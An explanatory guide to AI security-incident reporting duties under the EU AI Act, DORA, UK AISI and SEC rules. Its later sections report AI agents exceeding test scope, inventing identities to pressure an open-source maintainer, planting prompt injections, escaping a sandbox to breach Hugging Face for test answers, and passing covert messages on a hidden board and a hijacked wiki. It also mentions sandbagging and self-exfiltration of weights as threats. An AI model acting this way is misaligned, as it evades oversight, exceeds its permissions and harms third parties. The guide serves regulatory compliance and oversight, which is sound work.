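# Reporting AI security risks to the EU AI Office, EBA, ESMA, the UK AI Security Institute and the US SEC

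## Which of these bodies can require a report, and from whom?

A company may have to tell a public authority when the security of its artificial intelligence (AI) system fails or looks likely to fail. The EU AI Office can require reports from the developers of the most capable AI models, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can require companies with securities on the US market to tell investors about serious problems. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) help to write the reporting rules for banks and other financial firms, but those firms send nearly all their reports to other supervisors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot require a report from anyone. Which body matters to an operator, meaning anyone who develops, supplies or runs an AI system, depends on the operator's legal role, and a large company often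 has several roles at once.

### The five bodies

The AI Office gets its authority from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 55 requires the company behind a "general-purpose model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also had enforcement powers. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3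 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Those powers apply to companies that supply general-purpose models, not to the many businesses that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores creditworthiness, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* National authorities supervise most AI systems built on top of the models. But for the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices, the Office supervises systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So a model developer's own chatbot comes under the Office, while another company's chatbot running on the same model usually comes under a national authority.

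EBA is the EU agency for banking. It drafts technical standards, which the Commission then adopts as law, and it issues guidelines to national supervisors. Several of those standards add detail to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology risk in financial firms. Under DORA, a bank reports a major technology incident to the supervisor responsible for it (its "competent authority"), usually a national body or the European Central Bank. Reporting only to EBA would not meet this duty. EBA receives the details afterwards from the supervisors.

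ESMA does similar work for securities markets, but it also directly supervises a few kinds of firm, including credit rating agencies, and those firms do report to it. EBA, ESMA and EIOPA, their counterpart for insurance and pensions, are together the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs). In July 2026 the three issued a joint statement on advanced AI, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). In it they describe their mandate as promoting coordination and consistency among supervisors, and they give a long list of defensive measures, which they say creates no new requirements. The ESAs have more direct power over the technology suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial sector. They oversee these companies themselves and can demand information from them. By July the ESAs had questioned some of these suppliers about how they handle the new AI risks,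 and the ESAs plan to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations.

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests leading models, often before release, and says its purpose is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe". No statute gives it authority over companies, but developers voluntarily share information with it, sometimes very sensitive.

The SEC is the US federal agency that regulates securities markets, under authority Congress first gave it in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Its rules apply to companies whose securities trade on US exchanges, including foreign companies, and it has separate rules for exchanges, brokers and investment advisers. A listed company must disclose a security problem if it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. A dangerous event with little bearing on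 the company's value might therefore never appear in a filing. The company files the disclosure with the SEC, which makes it public, whereas incident reports to the European authorities are confidential.

### One company, several roles

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. A retailer that pays a contractor to build a chatbot and sells it under the retailer's own brand is therefore a provider.

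The other two roles do not depend on what a company does with AI. A financial firm falls under DORA because of the business it is licensed to do, such as taking deposits, processing payments or managing investments. A listed company owes disclosure to investors whether it trains its own models or subscribes to someone else's.

A German bank whose shares also trade in New York might license a general-purpose model from an American developer, use it to build a tool that scores loan applicants, and deploy the tool under its own name. The bank would then be both the tool's provider and its deployer. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so once the high-risk rules apply, the bank would have to report a serious incident with the tool to a national authority. If the same failure is a major technology incident, the bank must also report it under DORA. If it is material to investors,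 the bank must also disclose it in the United States. Filing one of these reports does not satisfy the requirement to file the others.

The bank does not have to report to the AI Office under Article 55, because the American developer is the provider of the model (unless the bank alters the model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one). The developer must report if its model is in the systemic-risk class and was involved in a serious incident, which it may learn about only from the bank. DORA also requires the bank's contract with a technology supplier to oblige the supplier to help the bank when an incident affects the service it supplies.

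### Three kinds of AI security risk

People use "AI security risk" for at least three different situations.

Attackers can steal an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run the model without any of the developer's controls. They can also break into the servers, corrupt the training data, or write prompts that bypass the model's safeguards. Recital 115 of the AI Act, explanatory text that Mishcon de Reya prints beside Article 55, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. Article 55 requires the provider to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure.

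People may also use AI to attack others, which is the main concern of the European Supervisory Authorities in their July statement. They warn of tools that quickly find and exploit software flaws, strike infrastructure that many firms share, and take advantage of single points of failure. The victim may not use AI at all. A payment firm that loses its systems to malware has the same duties under DORA whether AI or a person wrote the malware, and it may never learn which. The provider of the attacker's model may have a separate duty to report. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents that the "development or use" of a model causes, which is broad enough to include misuse by a customer.

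In the third situation, an AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, takes harmful action that nobody asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from its own laboratory. In July 2026, its researchers tested seven models on simulated computer networks and set each agent a hacking challenge. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's volunteers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

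AISI found no resulting harm, and the conditions were unusual. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, but agents also exceeded that scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The case is good evidence that an operator can have a security incident without an intruder or a malicious user, though a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary products.

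One event can also be of more than one kind. The Mythos 5 agent planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to follow, which is known as prompt injection. AISI treated this as an agent out of bounds, but it would also have been an attack on an AI system for the owner of any assistant that obeyed. An operator that sorts events only by kind can therefore miss a duty to report, so it is safer to start by describing what happened and to whom.

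### Vulnerability, threat, incident and risk

Most reporting duties begin only after an incident, so it matters which of these four words describes what happened. The loan-scoring tool can illustrate all four.

If the tool follows instructions hidden in the documents that applicants upload, it has a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit. A fraud ring selling doctored payslips is a threat because it could do the damage, whether or not it has tried this bank yet. An incident is something that has happened, such as a doctored payslip getting through and the tool handing over other customers' records. Risk is an estimate made in advance. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and the bank should have had an estimate on file before the first payslip arrived.

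Before the records leak, DORA requires the bank to manage its technology risks, which includes finding and fixing weaknesses, but the bank generally doesn't have to send an incident report. This distinction spares supervisors many reports about weaknesses that haven't caused an incident. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that two pilot projects with advanced AI helped the UK government find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. A rule that treated each of those as an incident would have required more than a thousand reports.

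Even an actual incident has to be reported only if it is severe enough, and each regime measures severity differently. The AI Act covers serious incidents, which are those that lead to a harm on the Act's list, such as death or serious damage to property. DORA covers major incidents involving information and communication technology, which have to meet thresholds such as the number of clients affected. The SEC's test is materiality. A leak of a bank's customer records might be major under DORA but immaterial to the bank's shareholders, and cause none of the harms on the AI Act's list.

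Near misses mostly fall outside these reporting requirements. In AISI's case, the maintainer rejected the malicious code, so a harm-based rule would cover little of what happened. If the maintainer had approved it, there might have been victims and several reports to write. The Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that the British government would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported, but it left the details for later.

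The AI Office can learn of risks even when no incident has occurred. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the AI Office can ask to see that work at any time.

### Two common mistakes

The SEC set up its Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025 as part of its Division of Enforcement. The unit's lawyers and fraud specialists investigate suspected violations and recommend cases, but they do not write the disclosure rules. The SEC's commissioners adopt those by vote, usually after a public consultation. A listed company cannot meet its disclosure duty by telling the unit about a breach in confidence, because the duty is to inform investors.

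AISI is not a regulator like the EU AI Office, although both test advanced models and deal with the same few developers. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute (which took its present name in 2025) "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The document also says the institute is not responsible for any decision to release a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) adds that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

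Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend reporting duties for technology companies, but it would not make AISI a regulator. Companies would report to the relevant regulators and to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill was still before Parliament at the end of November, and the House of Lords was due to take it up again on 7 December.

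| Body | Legal force | Whom the duty binds | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Binding, under the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EBA | Helps write binding rules under DORA; its own statements are mostly guidance | Banks and payment firms | The firm's competent authority, which passes details to EBA |
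| ESMA | As for EBA, plus direct supervision of a few kinds of firm | Investment firms, trading venues, credit rating agencies and others | The firm's competent authority; ESMA itself for firms it supervises directly |
| UK AISI | None; cooperation is voluntary | Nobody | AISI, if a company chooses to share |
| US SEC | Binding, under US securities law | Companies with securities on US exchanges | Investors, through public filings with the SEC |

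## What must developers of the most capable models tell the AI Office?

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to notify the European Commission that it has such a model, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not set a number of days. The deadlines companies work to, from two to 15 days, come from a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code also agree to send the Office their plan for managing risk, a detailed report on each model by the day they release it, and a description of the attackers they are protecting the model against.

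### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

In principle, a model belongs in the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Capability is hard to measure before a model is finished, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the law presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. The Commission treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that number, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of a model between the two thresholds normally has only the basic duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

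Computing power is a rough guide to a model's capability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build strong models with less of it. The European Commission can therefore change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and says it would consider factors such as the model's test results, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

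The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification first among the extra duties. Article 52 of the Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. When it notifies, the company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

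These rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Article 54 of the Act also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as amended in July. The representative answers the Office's questions and checks that the provider has met its obligations. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the Office why. Providers of free, open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

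### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, and the July 2026 amendments did not change its wording. Only point (c) of its first paragraph requires developers to report, but most of what the AI Office reads results from the other three points.

Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. Point (c) requires it to track and document serious incidents, and to report them along with possible corrective measures. Point (d) requires it to secure the model and its infrastructure.

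Article 55 does not specify how strong an attacker a provider must withstand or what an incident report should contain. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) provides this detail, expanding the four points into ten commitments. Signing the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but it is not conclusive evidence.

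When testing a model, signatories agree to be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it. They also have to guard against the model detecting a test and underperforming on purpose. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified.

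Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company sets measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If it is not, the company agrees to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until the risk is acceptable.

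### What the AI Office receives before any incident

The earliest document is the Safety and Security Framework, the company's general plan for managing systemic risk. The company must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Framework describes the risk tiers, the protections each tier would require, and who in the company is responsible. It also includes the company's forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, so the Office can learn of a dangerous capability before the company has built a model with it.

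The Model Report covers one model or several closely related ones. The company explains in detail in the report why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the Office can see some of the model's behaviour directly. The company also supplies the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

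The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office believes it is acting in good faith, but it must immediately supply an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, the company normally sends an update every six months. It must also update the report whenever something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include near misses as well as serious incidents, so the Office may still learn about an event that doesn't require an incident report, though somewhat later.

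Each Model Report also describes the company's Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its protections should stop. These include at least insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define the outside attacker as a group about as capable as ten experienced security professionals, with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and also AI models, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

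The minimum does not mention foreign intelligence services. A company has to plan for them only if they fall under the catch-all "other expected threat actors", and the company initially decides whether they do. Two companies could therefore sign the same commitment and prepare for very different attackers. The AI Office can at least compare them, because each must state its goal in writing and explain how its protections meet it.

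An appendix lists the protections, which include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights, checking the background of staff who might get access, running models in isolated environments and hiring people to attack the company's systems. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in the Model Report. The security commitment ends once the company itself publishes the weights for anyone to download. It also does not cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

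Signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their security. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the full versions that the Office receives.

### What follows a serious incident

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the four groups of harm that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission (2025) says its draft guidance is for high-risk AI systems and does not deal with reports from model providers under Article 55. For those providers, the most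 detailed text is Commitment 9 of the Code, which has four measures.

Measure 9.1 covers how providers learn of incidents. A model's provider is often not the first to know, because the harm occurs in someone else's product or on a victim's network. Signatories therefore agree to look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also have to tell customers, users and companies that build on the model how to report an incident, either to the provider or directly to the authorities. In the earlier example, the German bank's staff should know whom to contact at the American developer before anything goes wrong with the loan-scoring tool.

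Measure 9.2 lists what the company must record and report, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended, at least approximately
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. the available evidence of the model's part in it
6. what the company has done or intends to do
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do
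8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed
9. any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

Only the first seven items belong in the initial report. If the company does not yet know one of them, it says so and files anyway. It can adjust the amount of detail to the severity of the incident. The root cause and wider patterns can follow, though the company will need to have kept the evidence. Samwald and colleagues warn that the relevant information is often scattered, and that some of it may have been overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. A company that deletes its logs after a week could have trouble explaining an incident it hears about after a month.

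Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines, which depend on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

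The deadline runs from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the harm. If a company hears on Monday that a cyberattack has wrecked a water-treatment plant, and learns on Thursday that the attackers probably used its model, its report is due on Saturday. The company cannot wait for proof, because it must report once it suspects that its model is reasonably likely to have contributed, even indirectly. The Code makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them. One event can also fall into several rows of the table, and the company then has to work to the shortest deadline to meet them all.

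The Code's five-day category has no direct counterpart in the Act's list of harms. Both would cover a breach that causes a blackout. If thieves copy a model's weights and then do nothing visible with them, a signatory has agreed to report the theft within five days, but a company that hasn't signed the Code might argue that no serious incident has happened yet.

After the initial report, the company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. "Resolved" means the company has remedied the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. Commitment 9 sets no limit on how long that may take, so an incident could stay open for a year, with the company sending a dozen or so intermediate reports and no final one.

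Measure 9.4 requires the company to keep its records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

### An example: stolen model weights

Suppose an American developer has signed the Code and sells access to a model in the EU. On Monday 11 January 2027, an alert shows that one of its servers sent an unusually large amount of encrypted data to an unknown address over the weekend. The security team does not know what the data was. On Tuesday 12 January, the team finds that the amount matches the size of the model's weights and that someone logged in with an engineer's stolen password. It concludes that the weights were probably stolen.

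The company now has a reasonable suspicion, so the five days run from Tuesday and end on Sunday 17 January. The Code uses "days" for incident deadlines and "business days" for several others, which suggests that weekends count, so it would be sensible to file on Friday 15 January. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules for enforcing the Act, starts each period on the next working day. But that rule covers time limits in the Act and in the regulation itself, so relying on it for a deadline in the Code would be risky.

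In its initial report, the company gives 9 January as the approximate start date and describes the stolen password and the copied file. It says it has found no victims so far, has blocked the password and disconnected the server, and does not know who took the weights. It recommends that the authorities ask large European hosting companies to watch for anyone running the model.

The first intermediate report is due by 12 February. If the company files it that day, the second is due by 12 March. In the first, the company can explain how the thief got the password and mention two failed attempts in December that it had not connected with each other at the time. It also has to revise other documents, including its Model Report, which said that the risks were acceptable partly because nobody could run the model without the company's safeguards. That is no longer true. The company should send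 the Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

By Friday 19 March the company has replaced its login system and reassessed what a criminal could do with the stolen model. It cannot get the weights back, but the definition of "resolved" requires it to undo the harm only where possible. If it treats the incident as resolved on that date, the final report is due by 18 May. The report's root-cause item calls for the model outputs that led to the incident, but an ordinary theft involves none, so the company would probably describe the failed protections instead. It must keep the final report until at least May 2032.

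The theft could also lead to a second incident with its own deadline. If the company learns on Wednesday 3 March that a gang has used the stolen model to cause irreversible damage to a power grid, it has until Friday 5 March to report that. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period, but a theft and an attack on a power grid are unlikely to count as similar.

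### The Commission's reporting template

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, and a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission wanted consistent, transparent reporting. The AI Office can compare incidents at different companies more easily if every provider describes the chain of events and the model's role under the same headings.

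The Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, and the Code contains the same statement. This should reassure a company whose lawyers want to know who was at fault before reporting, which will often be impossible within the two-day and five-day deadlines.

However, the statement does not promise immunity. A complete report describes which safeguards failed, and the Office may reasonably ask whether those safeguards were adequate under point (d) of Article 55. Reporting fully is therefore risky for a company with poor security, although leaving things out is also risky.

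### Companies that have not signed

Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. A company can sign part of the Code without signing the rest. In July 2025, xAI said it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, while Meta said it would not sign the Code at all.

A company that stays out of the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. Under Article 55(2), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses, or follow a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that carries a legal presumption of conformity. Once such a standard exists, it will replace the Code as the usual way to show compliance.

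No text requires a non-signatory to report a theft within five days, so it could design a different procedure. But it would have to persuade the Commission that its procedure satisfies "without undue delay", and the Commission can compare that procedure with the detailed deadlines that signatories follow. A company that took three weeks to report something its competitors report in five days would have to justify the delay.

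### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year, until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Office can now demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model under Article 92, order changes under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). It can also require a provider to take a model off the market.

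The procedural regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. During an evaluation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, after checking their links with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

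In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and an infringement must appear likely at first sight. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent on a court challenge does not count.

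The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Article 101 covers breaches of the duties themselves, refusing the Office access to a model, and giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A company that reports a theft on time can still be fined if it misstates the facts in reply to such a request.

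The amendments of July 2026 added another penalty, of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. It may apply to a developer's chatbot but not to the developer's duties under Article 55, because it comes from new Articles 75a to 75d, and Article 75 deals with AI systems that the Office supervises. However, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, describes the penalty as applying to providers of general-purpose models.

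The Office began using its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Providers in the systemic-risk class also received questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He says the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

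The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission has also set up a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise the Office and national authorities, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. Even so, the Office will depend heavily on what companies choose to report, because a unit of that size can re-run at most a small share of the companies' tests.

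## Must incidents in testing, or without visible harm, be reported to the AI Office?

The AI Act is unclear on both points. It excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and it defines a serious incident by the harm that results. A developer can therefore argue that the Act does not apply when an unreleased model breaks out of a test, or that an incident was not serious when its agents take over a stranger's website but damage nothing. The European Commission says it will assess each case individually. By autumn 2026 it had four prominent cases to consider, and outsiders had discovered at least three of them.

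### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's researchers were measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

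OpenAI says it learned of the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). But its staff had already seen a warning sign. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. Copies of the model had turned an internal OpenAI program into a message board, where they exchanged ways around the sandbox. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for about two months, until an unrelated outage revealed it. Staff cleared the board and closed the gaps that had allowed it. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the renewed sharing eventually led to the breach.

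The AI Office heard about the breach early. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before going public. If OpenAI first learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement, it must have told the Commission between 16 and 21 July, within the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cyberattacks.

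Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials Foo quotes described a briefing and expected more information from both companies, but did not say whether Anthropic had filed a formal incident report.

The next case came to light around the start of September. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki, a website that visitors can edit, and had used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* dates the events to the spring. OpenAI confirmed them on 5 September and called them a case of misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. Reuters established that the company's leadership had known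 for weeks.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but he would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report it. The report may have arrived after Euractiv gathered its information. Without a filing date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

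The fourth case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not sent a formal report. Euractiv took this as a sign that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly.

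All four incidents happened before the Commission could enforce Article 55, but the duty to report already applied, so the timing does not excuse a failure to report. It may make a fine harder to justify, at least for any delay before August.

### Does the exemption for research cover a model that escapes?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank cep, thinks the Hugging Face breach probably falls within this exclusion, because the model had not been released and the test was internal. He adds that Article 55(1)(c), the duty to report serious incidents, applies to providers of models already on the market. On this reading, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office voluntarily.

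That conclusion can be disputed, first because Article 2(8) itself makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed environment and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. An escape fits this definition poorly because it is unplanned and not meant to produce data. But it is also hard to describe an agent's actions on another company's servers as laboratory testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that start operating in the real world.

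The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing the model on the market. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support. It says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The case would be stronger for a model that already writes code for a company's commercial products than for one the company has only tested.

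Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex that a promise to assess incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". A developer has only days to decide whether to file, so it can't wait for the Commission to decide whether a test counted as market placement.

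Another argument relies on the parts of the Act that cover a model's whole lifecycle. A developer may have to notify the Commission of a model before its training ends. Recital 115 mentions incidents from a model's development as well as its use, and calls for protection throughout its lifecycle. These provisions would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. However, recitals only explain the binding articles, and the EU's courts do not allow a recital to override an article. A judge who thought that Article 2(8) clearly covered an internal test would probably not decide otherwise because of one word in Recital 115.

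### Incidents that involve both released and unreleased models

OpenAI used two models in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The exemption ends for each model on its release, so it seems unlikely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol could still have played a smaller part. That would be enough under the Code, which OpenAI has signed in full.

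*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office. Both parts of the claim could be true because the incident involved a mixture of models. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same, but OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

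Developers usually test their most capable models before release, often with fewer safeguards, so a reporting duty that begins at release would miss incidents in that testing. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and think the gap between what companies use internally and what they sell may widen. If it does, the duty would miss more and more of the incidents that regulators most want to know about.

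It can also be hard to say what counts as a separate model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a provider's later development of its model as part of that model's lifecycle if it builds on the same large initial training run. If OpenAI's unreleased model came from the same run as a model already on the market, the Commission could argue that it was not a new model. The answer would depend on technical records that the Commission would have to request from OpenAI.

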